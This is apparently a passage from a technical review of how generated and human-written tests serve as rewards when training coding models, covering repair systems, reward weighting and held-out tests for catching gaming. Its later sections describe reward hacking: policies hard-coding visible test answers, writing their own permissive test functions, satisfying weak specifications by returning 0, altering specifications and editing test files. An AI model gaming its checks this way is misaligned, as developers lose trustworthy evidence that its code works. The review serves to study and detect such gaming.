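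The program's documentation stated the property being tested for 78% of the tests. That documentation gives the properties a basis outside the model, like the exercise's sentence about shared endpoints. But a policy that writes new code may have only a short task description from which to derive properties.

These figures describe failed tests on mature software, where real bugs are scarce, so a failure is more likely to come from an incorrect property. A policy's programs contain many more bugs, so a larger share of failures would probably reveal real ones. The figures don't show how many properties were too weak, because a property that always passes never leads to a bug report.

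Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, measured how many bugs property-based tests miss. They used 16 faulty solutions that came with HumanEval and had Claude Sonnet 4 write property-based tests and ordinary tests for each problem. Each kind of test caught 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they caught 13. Tanaka and colleagues had first removed invalid properties and wrong expected outputs by hand or by rule, so these counts apply only to valid tests and don't measure how often the model writes them.

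### Repairing code without training

The best evidence that properties improve model-written code comes from repair, where the model's weights stay fixed. PGS, the system by He, Chen and colleagues, works as follows:

1. A model, called the generator, writes a program.
2. A second model, called the tester, writes five properties based on the task description and turns them into executable checks. PGS discards any check that contradicts the public examples.
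3. The tester writes 64 inputs, and PGS runs the program on them with the checks built in.
4. If the program violates a property, PGS picks the failing input with the fewest tokens and shows it to the generator, along with the output and the violated property.
5. The generator revises the program. The cycle runs up to five times.

The table gives pass@1 for the DeepSeek model and for Claude Sonnet 4. In Self-Debug, a model explains its own code and works through it to find mistakes.

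| Method | LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek | LiveCodeBench, Claude | CodeContests, DeepSeek | CodeContests, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| CodeT | 70.8% | 68.2% | 42.9% | 44.3% |
| Self-Debug | 72.5% | 72.8% | 45.8% | 49.9% |
| PGS | 76.5% | 75.5% | 49.7% | 55.9% |

PGS did best in every column, but properties account for only part of the gain. When He, Chen and colleagues added its components one at a time for the DeepSeek model on LiveCodeBench, choosing the shortest failing input raised pass@1 by 2.8 points. Switching to model-written properties added only 1.3 points, but the properties helped more once the human-written public examples had filtered out some of the bad ones, which added another 3.1. Allowing several rounds of repair added 4.9.

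This filter removes properties that reject a known right answer, but not properties that are too weak. In the interval exercise, the public example with output [1,3] would remove the rule that splitting must add an interval, but not the rule that two intervals may share one point, because [1,3] satisfies the second rule.

He, Chen and colleagues also measured how many wrong programs the properties caught. Before repair, 25.3% of the DeepSeek model's programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer. With the property checks built in, that fell to 12.6%, and nearly all the other wrong programs stopped at a failed check. The share of correct programs stayed at 64.4%, so the checks don't seem to have rejected correct code. Among programs that ran normally without the checks, these figures give a false-positive rate of about 0.5, a false-negative rate near 0, and a J of about 0.5. That would be a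 usable signal at the start of training, but about half of these wrong programs would earn the same reward as correct ones.

Using a different model as the tester didn't help. With the DeepSeek model as the generator, PGS reached 76.5% on LiveCodeBench when the same model wrote the properties, 76.1% when Qwen3-30B did and 74.9% when Qwen2.5 did. He, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the method does not depend on a particular pair of models. These scores are weak evidence about whether a more independent tester would catch more misreadings, because the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is itself a retrained Qwen2.5 model.

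Part of the benefit may also disappear in training, because a GRPO reward is only a number and doesn't include the violated property. Seeing that property helped the model find its mistake in another experiment, where the generator received the same failure either as a wrong output or as a violated property. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, one round of repair raised pass@1 from 28.1% to 32.0% with the wrong output and to 36.2% with the property.

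Metamorphic relations can also help before a program exists. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) describes a system that uses them to reword the task description in several ways and generates code from each version.

### Properties and specifications in training

Much less evidence comes from training. No published experiment seems to reward a coding model for satisfying metamorphic relations or to measure what property tests alone add to a reward. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) uses metamorphic relations in a GRPO reward, but its tasks involve reasoning about rules rather than code, and they have known right answers.

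In the closest experiment, *Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to use 12 largely unfamiliar software libraries. The tests came from the type annotations and assertions in each library's source code. They checked, for instance, that an output had the right type and shape and that repeated runs gave the same result. A program received a reward of 0.3 if it crashed while running, 0.7 if its output had the right type, and 1.0 if it passed the property tests.

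Kadam then compared the outputs of the programs that passed with those of reference programs. They matched for 95.4% of tasks with a single library call, 88.5% of tasks that combined a few calls, and 76.6% of full programs, so passing the property checks was weaker evidence of a correct result for longer programs.

Even so, most of the improvement remained under a stricter test. The table compares Kadam's own tasks and property tests with tasks from the libraries' official tutorials. Kadam scored the tutorial tasks by comparing outputs with the tutorial code. Option-GRPO, Kadam's method, also teaches the model reusable patterns of library calls and rewards concise code and agreement among samples.

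| | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Option-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own tasks, property tests | 28.5% | 52.7% | 61.4% |
| Tutorial tasks, reference output | 21.4% | 43.6% | 51.8% |

Ordinary GRPO gained 24.2 points by the first measure and 22.2 by the second, so the policy did not improve mainly by exploiting weak properties. But how much the property tests contributed is unknown, because the reward also gave credit for running without errors and returning the right type, and Kadam did not train a version without the tests.

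*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a *verifier* that tries to prove that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. The specification is a set of properties, and the proof replaces testing on random inputs. During training, a 7-billion-parameter model's reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%.

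Some of that reward was for programs that didn't do the task. One specification required only that the result be at least 0, so the policy returned 0. The proof was valid, and testing on more inputs could not have exposed the program, because it satisfied the stated property. In another task, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the policy called it. Tan examined only five validation tasks at each checkpoint, so it isn't clear how much of the reward came from such shortcuts.

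Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the specifications in a larger collection of 2,334 tasks and kept 1,149. On this set, the reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. A 30-billion-parameter model that could use the verifier's error messages over four attempts improved from 5.4% to 31.1%. These tasks were also harder than the original ones, so the lower scores don't show how much of the first result was due to shortcuts.

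A policy that writes or edits the specification can cheat even more easily by making it empty, for example with a condition that is always true. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications and gives no reward for empty ones. Without this rule, an empty specification that the verifier accepts could score higher than a meaningful one that the verifier can't prove.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, fixed the specification in advance and compared it with the one in each submitted program. Their main reward has these ranges:

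- 2 to 3 for a complete proof of the original specification
- 0 to 1 for an honest partial proof
- −1 to 0 for a program that the verifier accepts only because the policy changed the specification
- −2 or less for a program that assumes what it should prove

A partial proof earns the policy some credit for progress, but far less than a complete proof, so training doesn't favor incomplete solutions. Ma and colleagues also count the required proof steps before the policy starts, so it can't raise its score by setting itself easier ones.

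On DafnyBench, a set of human-written Dafny programs, the share of held-out tasks for which the model wrote both code and a complete proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a reward that only distinguished success from failure, the share reached 71.0%. In a related experiment where the model also had to fix issues in real Python projects, the share of fixes that passed the projects' own withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. People wrote the specifications in DafnyBench, so its results don't show how well this training would work with specifications from a model.

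## Putting human-written tests into the reward

Someone has to interpret the task correctly to choose the right properties to check, and a human-written test directly records how a person interpreted it. People can write only a few such tests per task, so developers usually combine them with many generated ones.

### Where human tests can enter

Human tests can enter the reward in several places:

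- They can determine the coder's reward alone, so that generated tests have no direct effect on it.
- They can judge the generated tests. The human tests show which sampled programs are correct, and a generated test earns a reward if it accepts those programs and rejects the others.
- They can act as a *gate*. A program must pass all of them before its results on the generated tests count.
- They can calibrate a selector such as B4 on a few problems, which then works on problems that have no human tests.

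Generated tests can also help without their results entering the reward, as in *CodeLift* (2026). The agent writes and runs its own tests while working on existing software. After each test run, the training system saves the current code, and trusted tests later score the saved versions.

*Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024) describes an early method for checking code repairs without training the model. The model works through its generated tests one at a time. Each test that the program passes is added to a list of "test anchors", and every later fix must still pass the whole list. On the CodeContests validation problems, GPT-4 scored 44% with the full procedure, compared with 19% with a single prompt. But generated anchors can also protect mistakes. If the model misreads the interval exercise in the same way when writing the program and a test, the program can pass that test, which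 then becomes an anchor and blocks the correct fix.

### Why the weighting matters

Suppose a task has ten human tests and many generated ones. One program exploits the generated tests, passing all of them but only 30% of the human tests. An honest program passes all the human tests but only 80% of the generated ones, because the other 20% have wrong expected outputs. If the human tests make up a share w of the reward, the two programs earn

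exploit = (1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.3 = 1 − 0.7w

honest = (1 − w) × 0.8 + w × 1 = 0.8 + 0.2w

The honest program earns more only if w exceeds 0.2/0.9, or about 22%.

| Share of human tests in the reward | Exploit | Honest program |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.825 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Gate: all human tests must pass first | 0 | 0.80 |

The small differences near the threshold matter because GRPO rescales them. In a group with four copies of each program, the exploit gets an advantage of +1 when w is 20% and −1 when w is 25%.

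A developer can end up below the threshold without choosing a weight. If the developer pools the ten human tests with 50 generated tests, w is only 17%. The exploit passes 53 of the 60 tests, and the honest program passes 50.

The subtler the bug, the higher w must be. If the exploit passed 90% of the human tests instead of 30%, w would have to exceed 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%.

A gate gives zero reward to any program that fails even one human test, so the developer doesn't have to choose a weight. On hard tasks, though, every program may fail, and then the policy learns nothing. A single wrong human test would also block every correct program.

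Neither a gate nor a high weight helps when the human tests don't cover the mistake. Suppose none of them contains touching intervals, so all eight programs for the interval exercise pass every human test. Subtracting the group's average removes the human tests' part of the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on the generated tests' part. If the programs differ only on the faulty generated test, training favours the five with the misreading exactly as it would without any human tests.

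If the coder's reward came only from the human tests, every advantage would be zero in this case, so the policy wouldn't move toward either the correct rule about shared endpoints or the wrong one.

### Rewarding the coder only with the dataset's tests

CURE, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, and CoVer, by Nunez and Najafirad, each use one model to write 16 programs and a set of tests for every task. A program's reward depends only on how many of the dataset's own tests it passes, so the model can't raise it by writing easy tests, which removes the incentive for self-collusion.

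CURE gives the generated tests a separate reward for telling correct programs from wrong ones. It counts a program as correct if it passes all the dataset's tests. A generated test that accepts every correct program gets a point for each wrong program it rejects. A test that rejects any correct program loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

In the interval exercise, three programs are correct and five contain the misreading. The test that expects [1,3] earns 5 points, the faulty test loses 5, and a permissive test that every program passes earns 0. But if the dataset has no test with touching intervals, all eight programs count as correct and all three generated tests earn 0.

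CoVer scores each program by the share of the dataset's tests it passes, rather than by whether it passes them all, because hardly any program does early in training. A generated test gets a higher reward the better its results predict these shares, but it gets no reward unless programs with higher shares tend to pass it more often.

In one of its examples, the task was to count the sequences of N positive integers whose product is M, and eight of the 16 programs were correct. All eight correct programs and only one wrong one passed a test with N = 3 and M = 12, so that test received a high reward. All 16 programs passed a test with N = 1 and M = 1, so that test received no reward, although its expected output was right.

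Both papers trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on about 4,500 CodeContests problems. The table gives average pass@1 over five benchmarks:

| Training | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 35.8% |
| CURE | 34.5% | 42.1% |
| CoVer | 35.9% | 42.9% |

The gap between CURE and CoVer is small, and the papers used slightly different sets of evaluation problems. Models that already reason at length gained less. CURE raised Qwen3-4B's average only from 63.4% to 64.9%.

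More than half of CoVer's improvement comes from the dataset's tests alone. When Nunez and Najafirad trained the 7B model only to write code, with the same coder reward, it reached 33.5%. Learning to write tests added another 2.4 points. The generated tests never affected the coder's reward, so this benefit must have come through the weights the two roles share.

The extra 2.4 points are probably not just chance, because a second full run of CoVer scored 35.3%, still 1.8 points above the coder-only run. However, CoVer took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 46 for the coder-only run, and no coder-only run used the full 72.

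The reward for the tests also has to favour useful ones. When Nunez and Najafirad rewarded tests mainly for accepting programs, the 7B model reached 33.9%, only 0.4 points more than without test writing. It reached 34.8% with a yes-or-no verdict instead of the share of tests passed.

In CURE's ablation, training only the coder did not make the model better at writing tests, which matters when the model uses its own tests to choose among 16 programs. The full method raised the model's accuracy by 9.0 points in that setting and by 5.3 points when it made a single attempt.

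CoVer also shows why generated tests should not replace the dataset's tests in the coder's reward. On problems outside the training set, 86.8% of the programs that passed all 16 generated tests were correct according to the dataset's tests. The other 13% were wrong but would have earned the full reward if it had depended only on the generated tests.

One such program had to maintain two lists, change single entries, report minimums and copy one list onto the other. It made both names refer to the same list instead of copying, so a later change to one also changed the other. The bug appears only if a test copies a list, changes one of the two and then queries the other. None of the 16 generated tests did that, but the program failed four of the dataset's eight tests. Under CoVer's rule it would receive 0.5 instead of 1.

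### Where the "ground-truth" tests came from

Papers often call a dataset's tests "ground truth", but people did not write all of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues classified the tests in several datasets by origin:

| Dataset | Origin of the tests |
|---|---|
| MBPP, HumanEval | Written by hand |
| APPS | Collected from websites |
| CodeContests | Mutation of existing inputs |
| TACO | Inputs written by a language model |

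CodeContests has about 100 tests per problem on average, including mutated tests whose expected outputs come from human-written solutions. The results of CURE and CoVer may therefore depend more on those solutions than on human-written tests. The mutated tests are still largely independent of the policy, because their expected outputs don't reflect the policy's misreadings of the problem.

The weakness of these tests is their illegal inputs, which can make a correct program lose its reward. CURE then also counts the program as wrong, which distorts the rewards for the generated tests. CoVer's partial scores should reduce the harm, since a program that fails one illegal test loses only part of its reward.

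The label is even more misleading for KodCode, whose model-written tests Code-A1's comparison calls human-annotated.

Human authors make mistakes too. Wang, Liu and colleagues mention a faulty test in Problem J of the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a leading programming contest for universities. They consider hand-written tests too expensive for large training sets and suitable mainly for small evaluation sets. A developer who wants to know how much a human anchor contributes should therefore record separately where each test's input and expected output came from.

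### Recalibrating a selector with ten labelled problems

Fan and colleagues tested the smallest amount of trusted data. Their method, DyB4, is meant to counter selector drift by adding ten labelled problems, each with a reference solution and tests, to ZeroCoder.

DyB4 chooses the two settings of B4's priors, α and β, again before every training step:

1. The current policy writes programs and tests for the ten labelled problems.
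2. B4 picks a program for each problem under each of 80 combinations of settings.
3. DyB4 keeps the combination whose chosen programs most often pass the trusted tests.
4. B4 uses that combination to compute rewards for the unlabelled problems.

The ten problems also provide ordinary rewards based on their trusted tests. To separate the two uses, Fan and colleagues gave the same ten problems to ZeroCoder with other selectors, which used them only for rewards. These selectors were a count of passed tests, CodeT and B4 with two fixed combinations of settings. The table gives the average of six coding scores:

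| Model | Before training | Best selector without labels | Other selectors with ten labels | DyB4 | All problems labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.0% | 20.2% | 18.8% to 19.7% | 21.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 34.6% | 32.5% to 33.8% | 35.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% to 37.4% | 42.2% | 43.2% |

DyB4 beat the other selectors on all three models and nearly matched training with labels for every problem. With the 7B model, it beat the best of the other ten-label selectors by 4.8 points. Using 50 or 100 labelled problems worked about as well as using ten. Recalibration took only 2% of the training time.

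The size of DyB4's advantage is uncertain because the scores seem to vary by a few points from run to run. Adding the ten labelled problems to the other selectors should have helped slightly or made no difference, but the score fell in eight of twelve comparisons, by as much as 2.7 points. DyB4 led the best selector without labels by 0.9 to 2.4 points, which is smaller than the largest of those drops. Its first place on all three models is better evidence of an advantage than any single lead.

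It is also surprising that ten problems are enough to choose among 80 combinations. Each problem changes the success rate by ten percentage points, so many combinations must tie. Perhaps the exact choice hardly matters as long as the method avoids clearly bad settings.

Calibration can't correct a misreading of a particular task. The ten problems show how far to trust agreement in general, but not whether touching intervals count as overlapping.

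### Using generated tests alongside public ones

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether generated tests can replace a problem's public tests or add to them. Its method, TCS, trains one model to write both code and tests. As in CURE and CoVer, the reward for code depends only on the dataset's tests.

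The test writer sees the task and one of the policy's recent programs, and its training has two stages:

1. At first, a test earns a reward if a reference solution returns its expected output. An exact copy of an example from the task description earns nothing.
2. Once about 75% of the tests are correct, a test must also make a specific wrong program fail.

Starting with the second stage didn't work well, because the model almost never earned a reward.

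To choose among programs, the trained model writes 32 programs for a problem and one test for each program. The selector returns the program that passes the most tests. If public tests are available, they act as a gate, and the generated tests rank only the programs that pass them. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, which has about 2.6 public tests per problem:

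| Tests used to choose a program | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| Generated tests | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| Public tests, then generated tests | 46.2% | 54.8% |

Before training, the public tests alone reached 46.0%, three points higher than 32 generated tests. Adding the generated tests to the public ones made almost no difference.

Training made the generated tests much more useful, but they still did not replace the public ones. Adding the few public tests after training raised accuracy by another six points, whereas increasing the number of generated tests from 32 to 128 raised it by only 1.7 points, to 50.5%.

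Generated tests improve on a gate only if they catch wrong programs that passed it. On TACO, choosing among 16 programs with a single public test scored 36.3%, and adding the generated tests raised this to 39.4%. With a model trained only in the first stage, where a test just has to be correct, the generated tests added less than one point. TACO has no public tests, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the first evaluation test as one, which inflates the scores with and without generated tests alike.

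In one case, three of the 32 programs for a difficult contest problem passed all the public tests. Only one of the three was correct, and a single generated test eliminated the other two.

Most of the coder's improvement again came from the dataset's tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 14.4% of LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt before training, 18.5% after training only to write code, and 20.6% after TCS. All of this training used TACO, so a model had written many of the "trusted" inputs. The test writer also needed a reference solution for every training problem.

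None of these experiments compares a gate with a weighted sum as the coder's reward. The evidence that a gate works well comes from choosing among finished programs, where the policy cannot adapt to the tests. Chambon and colleagues use a related design in training. They use correctness tests as a gate, then rank the programs that pass by their speed on separate, larger inputs.

### When human tests are few, visible or missing

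Public tests are often too easy to serve as the only anchor. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026) notes that the public tests in standard benchmarks are often trivial and miss edge cases, and that writing better ones takes a lot of work. Some recent systems still accept a program as soon as it passes the public tests. One of these systems, CodeSIM, does better when it has more public tests.

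With only a few tests, a program can also pass by luck. If a task has yes-or-no answers and three tests, a program that answers at random passes all three one time in eight, and training then reinforces it. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* rules out the simplest case, a program that always gives the same answer, in the validation and test problems of its CodeContests dataset. It keeps a problem only if there are at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different outputs.

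Visible tests are a bigger problem because the policy can hard-code their answers. In the interval exercise, a program could return [1,3] when the input is exactly [1,2], [2,3] and treat touching intervals as separate everywhere else. It would pass a gate consisting only of that public example, and then pass any generated tests that contain the misreading. The reward should therefore include human-written tests that are not in the task description, preferably with several inputs for each rule.

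The policy shouldn't be able to look up the answers elsewhere either. *CodeLift* cut off network access and replaced each project's version history with a single starting commit, because the history could contain the reference solution.

Training on public tests alone may also teach a policy less than its pass@1 suggests. In Xu, Chen and colleagues' comparison with ERPO, it barely raised the 4B model's pass@16.

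CURE and CoVer can't reward the coder on tasks without any trusted tests. CoVer needs at least one per task. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without trusted tests to future work, warning that the code and the tests could then share the same invented behaviour. A developer could train a tester on labelled tasks and use it on the rest, as CURE's developers did, or calibrate a selector as in DyB4. In both cases, if the tests and the code misread an unlabelled task in the same way, nothing on that task corrects the error.

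Including some tasks with human-written tests might still limit the damage, as regular use of a perfect checker did in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. The share needed probably depends on how easily the policy can exploit the model-written tests on the other tasks.

If people have time to write only one test per task, they could choose an input on which the policy's programs disagree. For the interval exercise, eight programs would split five to three on [1,2], [2,3], and one human answer would settle which group is right. This method wouldn't find a misreading that all eight programs share, so someone should also read the task description for rules that are easy to misunderstand and write tests for those.

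## Holding back human-written tests to detect gaming

Once human-written tests enter the reward, the policy can learn to exploit them too, so passing them no longer proves that its code is good. A developer therefore needs *held-out tests*, which are kept out of the reward and used only to measure the quality of the code. If the policy's programs pass a growing share of the generated tests but not of the held-out tests, the policy may be *gaming* the reward, which means earning it by exploiting weaknesses in the tests instead of solving the tasks. Researchers often call this reward hacking.

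### Measuring the gap

The work starts before training:

1. Set aside a few hundred problems that the policy will never train on. They should resemble the training problems and have thorough tests that people wrote or checked.
2. Hold back some tests for a sample of the training problems too. A policy that memorises the answers to its training tests shows no gap on new problems.
3. Generate tests for all of these problems in the same way as for the rest of the training data.
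4. At regular intervals, save a *checkpoint* (a copy of the policy's weights), sample programs from it and run every program on both suites.

The *gap* is the share of programs that pass the generated tests minus the share that pass the held-out ones. Suppose a developer has reserved 500 problems and samples one program for each:

| | Start of training | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both suites | 240 | 300 |
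| Pass only the generated tests | 60 | 100 |
| Pass only the held-out tests | 20 | 15 |
| Fail both suites | 180 | 85 |

At the later checkpoint, 80% of the programs pass the generated tests and 63% pass the held-out ones, so the gap is 17 points. The problems on which the suites agree cancel out, which leaves (100 − 15)/500. If b programs pass only the generated tests, c pass only the held-out tests, and there are n problems, the standard error is

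SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √(115 − 14.45)/500, or about 2.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 13 to 21 points. Treating the two pass rates as if they came from separate sets of problems would give a standard error of 2.8 points, so it is useful to keep both verdicts for each program.

When there are several programs per problem, the developer should average within each problem and then compute the standard error across problems, because programs for the same problem tend to fail together. Small reserved sets give coarse results. Ma and colleagues measured their proof-writing models every five steps on 58 to 129 held-out tasks, so a one-point change was only one or two tasks.

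This standard error also accounts only for variation from the choice of problems. Two training runs with the same settings can produce different results, and estimating that variation takes repeated runs.

### Why the change matters more than the level

If the held-out tests are stricter, even an untrained model has a gap, so a gap of 17 points doesn't show that the policy has learned to game the tests. In the example, the gap was already 8 points at the start, so training can account for at most the other 9. The standard error of that 9-point increase is about 2.7 points if the results at the two checkpoints are independent, and smaller if the same problems cause the gap both times.

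Even a growing gap doesn't always mean that the model is gaming the tests more. Suppose 15% of the programs that pass the generated tests are wrong throughout training. If the share of programs that pass rises from 20% to 60%, the wrong programs among them go from 3% of all programs to 9%, simply because more programs pass. The developer should therefore also track the share of passing programs that fail the held-out tests. In the table, this share rises from 60 out of 300 (20%) to 100 out of 400 (25%), a much smaller increase than the doubling of the gap.

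The two pass rates should also be read separately. The held-out pass rate rose from 52% to 63% between the two checkpoints, so the policy got better at the tasks even though the gap widened. A rising pass rate on generated tests is much more worrying when the held-out rate stalls or falls.

A short lag doesn't prove gaming either. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, the policy had to repair proof annotations for real software, and at first only 3.1% of its held-out attempts passed the verifier. Nearly all the early reward was partial credit, so it could have looked as if the policy was collecting easy points. The held-out pass rate then rose to 68.8%.

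If the policy writes the tests, both the tests and the programs may change during training. To check whether the tests have changed, the developer can run the starting checkpoint's programs on the latest tests. If these programs pass more often than they did on the earlier tests, the tests have become easier.

### Finding out why a program passes only the generated tests

The 100 programs that pass only the generated tests could be there for several reasons, and a few checks help to sort them:

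- **Run a trusted solution on both suites.** If it fails a held-out test, that test is probably faulty. If it fails a generated test, the generated test is wrong, and the policy's program may share its misreading.
- **Try new inputs of the same kind.** If the trusted solution passes both suites, the generated tests were too weak to catch a wrong program. A program that stores the answer for [1,2], [2,3] will fail on [4,5], [5,6], while an honest program that overlooks only the empty list will pass.
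- **Look at the untrained model.** If its programs made the same mistake equally often and passed the same tests, training didn't create the mistake.
- **Read the code and the record of what the agent did.** Edited test files and stored answers are usually easy to recognise in a short program.

The 15 programs that pass only the held-out tests are also worth checking. Either the generated tests reject correct code, or the held-out tests miss a bug that the generated tests caught.

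Held-out tests can't detect every kind of gaming. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes agents that repaired real software and sometimes found the original fix online. A copied fix is correct, so it passes any held-out test even though the agent didn't solve the problem itself. Attempts that retrieved a solution passed the tests used for the reward 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

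However, suspicious behaviour doesn't always succeed. The Qwen Team's automated review found that 30% of attempts overfitted to visible tests, but only 52% of those passed. Counting suspicious actions therefore can't replace measuring correctness. The team does both, and also uses a model to check whether each task's tests match its instructions. That check is difficult, and the model's best version scored 81 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with human annotators, compared with 91 for judging whether the instructions were clear.

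### How held-out tests get used up

Developers who keep the checkpoint with the highest held-out score will usually overestimate how good it is, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 2 points, the top scorer will appear about 3.7 points better than it is. In practice the inflation is smaller, though not zero, because the checkpoints are tested on the same problems and so share some of the error.

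A developer also fits the system to the held-out set by stopping training when the gap widens, or by reading the held-out failures and adding similar tests to the reward. The held-out tests never enter the reward directly, but they influence which policy the developer keeps.

The remedy is to split the reserved problems into one set for monitoring and making choices and another that stays unused until every choice is final. But halving the 500 problems raises the standard error of the gap from 2.0 to 2.8 points, so a developer who expects to make many choices should reserve more problems from the start.

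### Training on leaky human-written tests

Held-out tests can catch only the errors they cover, and human-written suites can have thin coverage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment from July 2026 on what happens when such a suite supplies the reward. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems. The first was rewarded using MBPP's original tests, about three per problem. The second was rewarded using the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per problem, which are mostly automatically generated inputs with expected outputs from a reference solution. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps.

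Unlike in the usual setup, the human-written tests here are less strict than the generated inputs. Zhang also used extra tests of this kind to score both versions on 292 problems outside the training set.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute and predicted quite accurately on which problems training would later reward apparently wrong programs. The correlation between the audit's ranking of problems and the ranking from training was 0.80, and it barely changed after adjusting for difficulty. On the problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

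Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false positives on flagged problems | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives confirmed as wrong code | 48% | 45% | 63% |

The last row took the most work, because a program that fails an extra test isn't necessarily wrong. In an early check of 24 such programs, eight verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs under written rules. As the rules became more careful, the share confirmed as wrong fell from 69% to 60%, then to 47.57% (95% interval 36% to 61%). The others failed because of faulty extra tests, illegal inputs, differing output conventions or resource limits.

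During training, the Qwen model's reward was 8.37 points higher on the original tests than on the extra tests. This gap mostly reflects a steady difference between the two sets of tests rather than gaming. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the model wasn't learning to exploit the weak original tests.

The weak tests also did not measurably harm the model's code. On the held-out problems, the version trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. But a loss of 0.75 points would still have been more than a third of the gain from training, because both versions improved on the untrained model by only about two points.

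One reason so much reward for wrong code had so little effect is that GRPO gives a wrong program and a correct one the same advantage when both pass, so in most groups the correct programs benefit too. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so only wrong code gained. Zhang looked for signs that the policy was learning from those groups and found none. On the faulty problem that produced the most wrong programs, 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different. Zhang also sampled the untrained models on 11 such problems. On nine of them, the problem's typical wrong output was at least as common among programs that passed the weak tests as it was during training.

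Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for longer, running each for 800 steps three times with each reward. The share of groups in which only wrong programs passed did not grow. This result is fairly firm for DeepSeek, but the Llama runs were too noisy to rule out growth, since a rise of four percentage points would have gone undetected about 63% of the time.

The audit may be the most useful part of the study for a developer. Repairing the tests for only 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of the false positives. The stricter suite also had gaps. Across all runs that used it as the reward, 1.4% of rewarded programs failed the original human-written tests.

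### When the policy can define its own evaluation

A weak test suite did little damage in Zhang's experiment, but a different kind of weakness can dominate a training run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs training Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems.

In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own. A program earned the full reward if it passed either the real tests or the model's version. For each run, Deng and colleagues recorded the *onset* of gaming, the first step at which at least half of the sampled programs gamed the reward.

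The untrained model's rate of gaming did not determine the onset. Some models that gamed the tests more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway point than models that rarely did. The onset also varied among repeated runs with identical settings, so one clean run doesn't show that a training setup is safe.

Sampling more programs per problem tended to make gaming start earlier, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare trick and gives it a larger advantage. If one program in 1,000 uses a trick, a group of 16 contains it 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 does 6.2% of the time. If nothing else in the group passes, the program with the trick gets an advantage of √(G − 1), where G is the group's size, which is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Starting with easy problems also led to early gaming. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard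 problems for the end, when few correct programs compete with the trick.

Comparing held-out scores alone would have missed some of the gaming, because a program can solve the problem and still come with a test function that accepts almost anything. Deng and colleagues therefore examined the test functions directly and counted one as harmful if it accepted a program that always returns 0, rejected the reference solution, or tested less than the real suite.

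In the other runs, which resemble Zhang's more closely, the prompt showed a problem's example tests, and passing them was enough to earn the full reward. Among programs that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong attempts were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. One program for a grid-colouring problem stored the answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for all other sizes.

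Deng and colleagues used these records to build a simulator that forecasts the onset of gaming before a run starts. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the typical onset for the larger one with an average error of 11%. They also used it to choose orders for the training problems. In real runs, the chosen orders delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders. The simulator learns from runs in which someone has labelled the gaming, so it can only forecast tricks that the developer already knows how to detect.

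### Held-out tests and model judges

A developer can ask another model to read the code instead of running more tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared the two methods on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. They gave coding agents a folder with the problem, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that ran them, all of which the agents could edit. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

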